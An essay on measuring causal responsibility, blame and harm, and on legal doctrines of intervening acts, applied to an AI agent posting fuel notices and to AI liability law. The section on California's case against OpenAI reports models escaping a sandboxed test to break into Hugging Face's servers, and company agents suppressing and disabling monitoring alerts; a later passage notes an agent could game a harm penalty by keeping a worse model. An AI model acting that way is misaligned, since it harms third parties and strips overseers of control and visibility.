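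Degrees of responsibility are calculated from known facts. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame, when they must act without knowing the facts, as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they consider possible. If one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and nobody knows which, the one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the fuel agent sees an even chance that the manager will post at the same moment, and that either notice is sure to start a rush that would not happen otherwise. The agent's degree of blame for the rush is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

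This calculation can use either the beliefs a person held or the beliefs the person should have held. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, and a patient dies from it. The doctor's blame is zero given the doctor's actual beliefs, but it may be high given what the doctor should have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient.

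### Dividing ten hours

Disruption can be measured in hours, so an investigator might try to divide it into shares. On the day with both a notice and a rush, there were 10 hours of disruption. There would have been 6 hours with only the rush and 2 with only the notice.

| | Hours saved by removing it alone | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 3 |
| Rush | 8 | 7 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 |

The savings add up to 12 hours because each includes the 2 hours that are added only when a notice and a rush occur together. The Shapley value, which Triantafyllou and colleagues used to divide an effect between agents, avoids this double counting by averaging what each cause adds across every possible order of the causes. The notice adds 2 hours if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 3. The rush adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, for an average of 7.

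The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these four conditions: the shares add up to the total, causes with identical roles get equal shares, a cause that never adds anything gets nothing, and each cause's share in two combined problems is the sum of its shares in the separate problems. In the elections, if we treat the losing votes as fixed, each winning vote gets 1/6 of a 6–5 victory and 1/11 of an 11–0 victory.

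The Shapley value is useful when many agents do the same thing. Suppose ten agents in the town each post the same notice, and any one notice alone would have had the full effect of 6.2 hours. Removing one notice changes nothing, so a penalty based on that comparison is zero for every agent, and the 6.2 hours go unpenalized. The Shapley value assigns each agent 0.62 hours.

However, it can't distinguish a backup from the cause that produced the outcome. Suzy's throw and Billy's throw would each break the bottle alone, so each gets half, whichever one broke it. Shares also depend on who counts as a single actor. Suppose a rush happens only if both the east and west sides of town join in. If the investigator treats the two sides as separate actors instead of one, the notice and the two sides each get a third of the 2 joint hours. The notice's share then falls from 3 hours to 2.67, although the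 events are the same.

A more serious objection is that the notice made the rush much more likely, but the calculation treats the two as independent. Under the single-mood model, the notice made an expected difference of 9 hours that day, so a share of 3 hours greatly understates its effect.

One way to include this influence is to change what the second player contributes. Instead of the rush itself, let it be the customers' readiness to react, with customers who stay calm whatever happens as the alternative:

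| | Customers stay calm regardless | Customers react as they would |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0 hours | 1 hour |
| Notice | 2 hours | 10 hours |

The notice now adds 2 hours if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its share is 5.5 hours and the customers' share is 4.5. Under the model with independent moods, the shares are 5.7 and 4.3. The result therefore depends much less on the noise model than on how the investigator describes the customers' part.

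Weighting both orders equally is still a convention. Someone who thinks the agent should have taken the customers' behavior as given would attribute all 9 hours to the agent, while someone who thinks customers should stay calm after any notice would attribute 2 hours to it.

### Harm compared with a default action

Two actions can have the same average effect even though one of them leaves some people worse off than they would have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure this by comparing each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If U is how well off the person is, the harm is the expected value of

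max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action).

The benefit is the same expression with the two terms swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary difference in averages, so the definition splits that difference into gains and losses that would otherwise cancel out.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

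| | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

An agent that looks only at survival rates is indifferent between the treatments. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors would choose the first, which harms nobody. The 10% for treatment 2 assumes that a patient's chance of being killed by it doesn't depend on whether they would have recovered on their own. The survival rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0 to 20%.

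The fuel notice has the same problem. The weaker notice raises the chance of a rush from 0.4 to 0.5, and its average effect is 3.6 hours. Its expected harm compared with silence is between 3.6 and 5.2 hours, depending on how often a notice would prevent a rush that would have happened under silence.

Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from its objective. They compare this with ordinary caution in an example where Alice has invested $80 and asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and may shrink or cancel the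 investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm compares each result with what Alice's own investment would have earned, and never lowers her expected return.

A more realistic test used a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to the combined results of randomised trials, with a default dose of zero. The average effect on symptoms was greatest at 19.3 mg a day, and a weight of λ = 100 lowered the recommended dose to 17.3 mg. Giving up 2% of the average effect reduced expected harm by 90%, and giving up 0.2% halved it. These figures depend on the model's assumption that a patient's individual noise stays the same at every dose, which trials cannot test.

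Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on outcomes can lead an agent to choose a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. They prove only that such a change exists, not that an agent is likely to encounter it.

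### Harm when someone else would have done it

Measuring harm against a default action brings back the problem of the replaceable agent. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. The camp could hold rebels who are about to massacre refugees nearby, or it could hold the refugees. The drone bombs it and kills the refugees, whom the rebels would otherwise have killed. If the default action is to hold fire, the bombing leaves nobody worse off, so the simple measure gives zero harm. For cases the simple measure doesn't suit, Richens and colleagues offer a more complicated one that follows particular causal paths.

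Beckers and colleagues instead define harm using actual causation. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being. The drone's bombs caused the refugees' deaths, just as Suzy's throw broke the bottle, because the refugees live if we remove the bombs while holding fixed that the rebels killed nobody. If the default is survival, the drone harmed the refugees.

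The default is now a level of well-being instead of an action, and people can also disagree about which level to use. In another of their examples, a system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues see it as a strength that their definition brings such disputes into the open.

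Sometimes the dispute is about how the injured person would have reacted. A self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in 8 seconds, but its rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. If the default action is to do nothing, the car only benefited Bob, because the collision would have injured him more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If the default action is to alert him, the car's harm depends on whether he could have done that in 8 seconds.

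Beckers and colleagues also object that the measure Richens and colleagues base on a default action lacks a sophisticated account of actual causation. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful, and that nobody can compute it except in simple models with few variables. It can't be used on the aripiprazole model, for example, where both the dose and the patient's response vary continuously.

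## When does another person's choice end legal responsibility?

If station owners sue the fuel company over a rush, the court first decides whether the loss would have happened without the company's wrongdoing. Lawyers call this factual causation and usually settle it with the but-for test. The court then decides whether the company should be held responsible for the loss, given what other people did to bring it about. This stage is traditionally called legal causation. Disputes about intervening actors, people whose choices come between the first actor's conduct and the outcome, mostly belong to this second stage.

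In a negligence case, the but-for test compares the outcome with a baseline that removes only the breach of duty and keeps the rest of the defendant's conduct, so the baseline is often not inaction. Suppose the agent's notice was careless because it exaggerated the shortage. The baseline is then a careful notice instead of silence. If that is the calmer notice from earlier, with its 0.3 chance of a rush, expected disruption in the baseline is 4.4 hours. The carelessness then accounts for 2.4 hours, compared with 6.2 hours with silence as the baseline.

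The choice of baseline can decide the case. Compared with silence, the probability that the notice was necessary for a rush that followed it is at least 0.83. Compared with the careful notice, the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5. A claimant normally has to show that the carelessness "more likely than not" caused the loss, which requires a probability above 0.5. The claim therefore just fails if a single mood governs the town, because the probability is then exactly 0.5, but it succeeds if moods are independent, because the probability is then 0.7.

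In October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously abandoned the term "legal causation" in negligence cases in *Hemmings v Padmore*. *The dustbin of history* (Plaxton, 2026) quotes the judges' explanation that only the first stage is strictly about causes. The second stage, which they now call "remoteness", is a judgement about whether the wrongdoing and the injury are connected closely enough for the defendant to be liable. English courts still speak of a chain of causation that an intervening act can break.

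### A free, deliberate and informed choice

The best-known rule about intervening actors comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this rule, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility if the second person means to exploit the situation the first created and isn't acting together with the first.

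The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. A man had asked Simon Kennedy for something to help him sleep. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts that Kennedy warned him to take care that he didn't go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself and soon stopped breathing. He would not have died that night without Kennedy's syringe, so the but-for test is met, but the Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. They held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a "fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies.

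They reasoned from the assumption that people have free will. They quoted the scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging you to do something may make you much more likely to do it, but doesn't cause you to do it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. By contrast, the total effect of the fuel notice consists mostly of making a rush more likely.

English courts spent seven years considering how much a person must know for a choice to count as informed in the case of Benjamin Field. Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, who changed his will in Field's favour. In 2015, Farquhar died after drinking whisky that Field had supplied and taking his prescribed sedative, Dalmane. A jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The judge had told the jurors that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of death, even if he agreed to drink it, unless he knew that Field meant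 it to kill him.

The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021. It reasoned that Field's hidden intention changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing, because he believed he was drinking with someone who would look after him. The judges compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to help if anything goes wrong.

In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), a different panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the conviction. The swimmer goes in because of the promise, but there was no evidence that Farquhar thought the whisky was dangerous, or that his decision to drink it depended on what Field might do in an emergency. The panel saw no legally important difference between Field supplying the whisky and Kennedy supplying the heroin.

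The case would have been different if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative. Farquhar would then not have chosen to take the drug, and his decision to drink the whisky would not have been fully informed, because the drug made the whisky much more dangerous. Field had secretly drugged him before, but the trial judge never asked the jury to decide whether he had done so that night.

The prosecution appealed to the UK Supreme Court, and one question in *R v Field* (2026) was whether to reconsider *Kennedy*. The court unanimously dismissed the appeal in December 2026, and Field faces a retrial. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the court held that *Kennedy* remains good law, and that a decision to drink or take a drug isn't uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends it to be fatal.

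Making an "informed" choice in this sense depends mainly on knowing the danger of the act, and much less on knowing other people's motives. Customers who fill their tanks after reading a true fuel notice would therefore have made an informed choice, even if the agent hoped for a rush, but customers who rush because the notice invented a shortage would not. The analogy is loose, since *Kennedy* and *Field* are about homicide, and Lord Bingham said in *Kennedy* that causation is not a single concept that courts can apply without regard to context.

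### When the chain holds

Another person's act doesn't break the chain of causation if that person had little real choice. In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man held a teenage girl in front of him as a shield and fired at armed police, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction because the officers had responded to his shots in self-defence and in the course of their duty.

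A person who acts by mistake doesn't break the chain of causation either. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it unused on a mantelpiece, where a small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder. Neither the nurse nor the child knew what the bottle contained, and the child was also too young to count as a responsible actor.

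Courts usually hold a person who creates a danger responsible for injuries to rescuers, even though rescuers choose freely and often know the danger. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a police officer was hurt while stopping them. The officer recovered damages from the driver's employer. Neither the boy's act nor the officer's decision to intervene broke the chain of causation, because one should expect both when horses are left in a crowded street.

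The fourth exception applies when the first actor had a duty to guard against the act that occurred. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to work on an island and, according to the yacht owners, went to bed and left them unsupervised. Seven escaped at night, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable. Lord Reid said that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "very likely", and boys escaping from an island by boat were very likely to take one moored nearby.

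Some cases are hard to place under any of these headings. In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw sulphuric acid over a man and left him paralysed and in constant pain. He later asked for euthanasia, which doctors in Belgium lawfully carried out. The trial judge ruled that his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary, and so broke the chain of causation. In 2018, the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and sent the question to a jury. Critics argue that this departed from *Kennedy*. But it is also hard to accept that someone who causes unbearable pain has no responsibility for the death if the victim chooses to die rather than endure it.

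### An email fraud

A business dispute decided on 29 April 2026 shows how far the two stages can diverge. Logix, an Irish company, was buying two aircraft engines from Siam Aero, a Thai company. Fraudsters obtained an email and began writing to each side from addresses a few characters different from the real ones. The companies then unknowingly corresponded through the fraudsters, who replaced Siam Aero's bank details with their own before passing on the contracts and invoices. Logix paid the fraudsters $824,900.

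Logix sued Siam Aero for breaking a promise to keep their documents confidential by emailing them to strangers. Both sides accepted that the assumed breach met the but-for test, because the fraud would have failed without Siam Aero's emails. Comparing outcomes with and without the emails would therefore attribute the whole $824,900 loss to them. In *Logix Aero Ireland Limited v Siam Aero Repair Company Limited* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that Siam Aero owed nothing because its emails were part of the opportunity for the fraud, not the cause of the loss.

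The judges gave weight to the order of events. The fraudsters were already at work before Siam Aero sent them anything, so the fraud caused the breach as well as following it. The High Court judge who first rejected the claim had also pointed out that the fraud needed emails from both companies. Removing either company's emails would have saved the full sum, so testing each company separately counts the loss twice. The Shapley value corrects this by splitting the sum, which the court didn't do.

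Logix relied on a 1918 case, *London Joint Stock Bank v Macmillan and Arthur*. A partner in a firm had signed a cheque for £2 with gaps around the figures and the amount in words left blank. A clerk changed it to £120 and cashed it. The firm bore the loss, even though the clerk's act was a deliberate crime, because customers owe their bank a duty to write cheques in a way that makes forgery difficult. Siam Aero's promise, however, was mainly meant to keep commercial information from competitors, and nothing in it suggested a duty to protect Logix from being deceived.

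A second cause doesn't always displace the first. The judgment also cites a 1950 case in which a warehouse failed to send goods to a ship, and someone then wrongly issued a document stating that the goods were on board. The owner's loss required both mistakes, but the warehouse was still liable because its breach remained an effective cause. Courts have said that a later event breaks the chain of causation only if it destroys the "causative potency" of the earlier one. Judges decide whether that has happened partly by common sense, an approach that the court acknowledged academics have heavily criticized.

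### Asking which risk made the conduct wrong

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential statement of US law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The same limit applies when another person's independent act also caused the harm, so the court doesn't need a separate rule for free choices. American lawyers call an act that ends the first actor's liability a "superseding cause". Under the *Restatement*, a court applies that label because it has found that the harm lay outside the original risk.

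One of its illustrations is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was a factual cause of the injury, but it was careless because of the risk that somebody would be shot, so the hunter isn't liable for the toe. The hunter would be liable if the child had fired the gun and hit someone.

The *Restatement*'s limit makes the four exceptions easier to explain. Careless supervision on the island risked the boys escaping and doing damage, and leaving horses in a busy street risked something startling them and someone trying to stop them. But the limit gives defendants less protection when an informed adult makes a choice. The obvious reason not to supply heroin is that the buyer may take it and die. If a court applied only the *Restatement*'s limit, that death would be within the risk, and the buyer's choice would matter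 mainly as the buyer's own fault. This doesn't contradict *Kennedy*, which was a criminal case, because the *Restatement* covers civil claims.

An exaggerated warning in the fuel notice is careless because it could cause a rush. A rush is therefore within the risk that makes the warning careless, whether or not the customers who join it are fully informed. A pickpocket's theft from someone in the queue also depends on the notice, but few people would give that as a reason for wording notices carefully. A penalty on total financial loss would count losses from both the rush and the theft against the agent.

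### People who act after an AI

A person may act after an AI, as fuel customers do after reading the notice, or an AI may act after a person, as the agent does when its operator switches it on and it decides to post. English lawyers expect courts to treat these situations in nearly opposite ways.

The fullest account is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026. The statement aims to cover harms that nobody intended. It doesn't bind courts, but judges are likely to consult it.

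The UKJT legal statement follows the traditional rule for people who act after an AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the statement's comparison with a knife manufacturer, which knows that some people will misuse its knives but isn't generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. A developer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts must be for the developer to be liable.

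The user may also be careless rather than malicious. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the statement's example of someone who asks an AI to plan a driving route and is then hurt on the road. If the driver knew that the route was hazardous and that another route would have avoided the danger, a court would probably reduce the damages. Reducing damages lets courts account for the driver's choice without ending the developer's responsibility.

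The knife comparison works best when an adult sets out to do harm and uses an AI as a tool, and less well when the AI helped to form the decision. In a civil complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence while the company falsely assures users that it is safe. The Attorney General also alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts and that the product causes behavioural addiction.

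Each of these allegations bears on one of the exceptions. In *Kennedy*, the Lords were referring to responsible adults, not people who can't fully control their behaviour. False assurances of safety would make a choice less informed, as they did for the weak swimmer, and expert warnings would make the harm more foreseeable. If Florida proves these allegations, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that its users' own decisions ended its responsibility. OpenAI's position would be stronger if the person concerned was an adult who understood the risk.

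### AI systems that act after people

When an AI acts after its developer or deployer, its independence doesn't by itself free them from responsibility. The UKJT considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

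With a human intervener, by contrast, a freer choice is more likely to relieve the first actor of responsibility. The two cases differ because an adult who breaks the chain of causation can be sued or prosecuted in place of the first actor, while an AI has no legal personality. If an AI's decision broke the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. The UKJT's rule thus rests more on policy than on how AI systems decide, and it would apply equally to a system whose choices were as free and informed as a person's.

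Because an AI lacks legal personality, people it harms also can't get compensation through vicarious liability. An employer is often vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit, but only if the employee is liable too, and an AI can't be. Some duties can't be delegated, however, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. If an AI causes harm that such a duty covers, the employer or hospital is likely to be liable even if it used the AI carefully.

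When several parties contributed to a harm and no single breach was necessary or sufficient for it, English courts may accept proof that each breach "materially contributed" to the damage instead of insisting on the but-for test. In its statement, the UKJT sees no reason in principle to treat AI harms differently. If ten agents sent identical notices, any one of which would have had the full effect alone, a court would instead need something like the NESS test.

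California has made part of this approach law. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, they may not assert as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present other defences, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, presents it as a response to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

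The statute rules out one argument but doesn't make anyone liable. A Californian fuel company sued over its agent's notice couldn't argue that the agent decided to post it by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a notice or that customers chose to rush. The argument about a person's choice would matter most in those children's cases, because a person acted after the AI, and AB 316 leaves the legal effect of that act to ordinary law.

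### California's case against OpenAI

The first major test of these ideas involves an AI that acted after people did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers.

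California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the suit, Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and calls its conduct a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it is being singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

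The state's argument about causation rests on foreseeability. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. If the allegations are true, this is a strong argument under the *Restatement*'s approach, because developers isolate a model that is practising cyberattacks in case it attacks something real, as this one did. OpenAI could answer that nobody could have predicted an unknown vulnerability, but courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about.

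The state's suit also cites an October report in which OpenAI said it had discovered that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A discovery made in October can't show what the company should have expected in July. The report is more relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters because the state wants a court to order changes to how the company works.

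OpenAI's reply is also a weak answer to the causation argument. If every laboratory has identified the problem, an incident of this kind is easier to foresee. The reply may still help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than was usual at the time.

A nuisance claim of this kind doesn't require the state to measure the harm from the attack, so the court may never need to estimate how much worse off Hugging Face was. But California also asks that OpenAI give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. Calculating those profits would require estimating what the company would have earned if it had developed its models more safely. That scenario would diverge from actual events well before July, and customers and competitors might have behaved differently for months.

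### Rules that developers write for models

Developers must decide, before any court rules on the question, how a model should treat harm that depends on someone else's choice. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models holds direct harms to a higher standard than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who then breaks into a house, though both may have done something wrong.

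This resembles Hart and Honoré's principle, except that a third party's free choice only reduces the weight given to the harm. The model is also supposed to consider how likely and how severe the harm is, how much its help adds to what is freely available (a but-for comparison), and whether it would be a distant cause or a direct contributor. For the most serious harms, such as helping make biological weapons capable of mass casualties, the model must refuse without weighing these factors, however free the other person's choice would be.

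The constitution deals with foreseeability by having the model imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. The model can safely answer some requests even if most senders mean harm, because the information does little damage, but it should refuse others that are so dangerous that even one sender in a million misusing the answer would be too many. The model is then choosing a policy for all of these senders, and it can estimate the probability that one of them will misuse the reply.

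Under the constitution, a user who lies to an AI to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the result. The AI is then the uninformed actor, like the nurse with the laudanum in *Michael*. She bore no responsibility because she had no reason to suspect anything. A model often has some reason for suspicion, since people are known to lie to models, so the constitution's standard is only a sensible reading of the available information.

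### What a formal baseline could borrow

The legal questions can't be read off a comparison of outcomes. In each of the following situations, a rush has probability 0.1 without the notice and 0.6 with it, so the notice's total effect is always 6.2 hours:

| Situation | Would customers' choices probably break the chain? |
|---|---|
| The notice is true, and customers decide to fill up | Yes |
| The notice is true, but the agent hopes for a rush | Yes, if courts extend *Field* to such cases |
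| The notice invents a shortage | No, because customers are misinformed |
| The notice is true, but the company had promised station owners to prevent rushes | No, because it had a duty to guard against them |

A designer could still turn one of the questions, whether a choice was informed, into a calculation. At Field's appeals, his lawyer argued for a but-for test, under which jurors would have had to be sure that Farquhar would not have drunk the whisky without the deception. To apply a similar test to the fuel notice, the designer adds a third world in which the agent posts an accurate notice, and calculates how many customers would still have rushed.

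Take the exaggerated notice again, with the calmer notice as the accurate one. When a notice is up, a rush adds 8 hours. The total effect then has three parts:

| Part of the effect | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption if customers behave as they would after silence | 2.8 − 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Rushes that an accurate notice would also have caused | 8 × (0.3 − 0.1) | 1.6 |
| Rushes that depend on the exaggeration | 8 × (0.6 − 0.3) | 2.4 |

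A rule modelled on Hart and Honoré would leave out the middle part, where customers knew what they were doing, and count 4.6 hours against the agent. If the notice were accurate, it would count 2.2 hours. The rule improves on a path-specific objective, which counts 2.2 hours for either notice and so gives the agent no reason to be accurate. It also improves on a penalty for the total effect, because an agent that has told the truth gains nothing by locking the pumps against customers who made an informed choice.

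Other legal rules give different figures. A court would count all 6.2 hours if the company had a duty to prevent rushes, but only 2.4 hours if just the exaggeration were wrongful. Customer data can't show which duties the agent owes, so the designer has to decide that before choosing a figure.

The designer must also specify what an accurate notice would contain. The amount of fuel left clearly belongs in it. It is less clear whether the notice should mention that the agent earns a reward for every reader, a question similar to the one that divided the judges in *Field*. If the agent can decide this itself, it has an incentive to choose the accurate notice that would have caused the most rushes, because that makes the exempt part larger.

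Whether a choice was free is harder to calculate than whether it was informed. One could compare a person's choice with the choice they would make if a threat were removed, which would distinguish the police officers in *Pagett* from the man in *Kennedy*. But this works only after somebody has decided what counts as a threat. A low fuel gauge also puts pressure on a customer, and the notice increases that pressure.

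Courts test foreseeability by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have foreseen. An agent with a model of its surroundings already produces forecasts, but if the penalty covers only what that model predicts, the agent can lower the penalty by having a worse model or by not looking. The penalty would need to cover what the agent should have foreseen, perhaps as judged by a separate forecaster that the agent can't influence. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for this standard, since it can use the beliefs an actor should have had.

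The largest danger in borrowing the rule is that exempting informed choices encourages an agent to scapegoat people, such as a fully informed radio presenter. Criminal law partly addresses this problem through complicity, which makes people liable for helping or encouraging someone else's crime. Critics of the 2021 decision in *Field* argued that complicity is the right way to deal with people who work through others, instead of stretching the idea of causation. But complicity requires that the other person commit a crime. The man in *Kennedy* committed no crime by injecting himself, so the Lords could not convict Kennedy as his accomplice. A presenter who reads out a fuel warning commits no crime either. A designer who exempts informed choices would therefore need a separate penalty for recruiting people, even when they agree to do something lawful.
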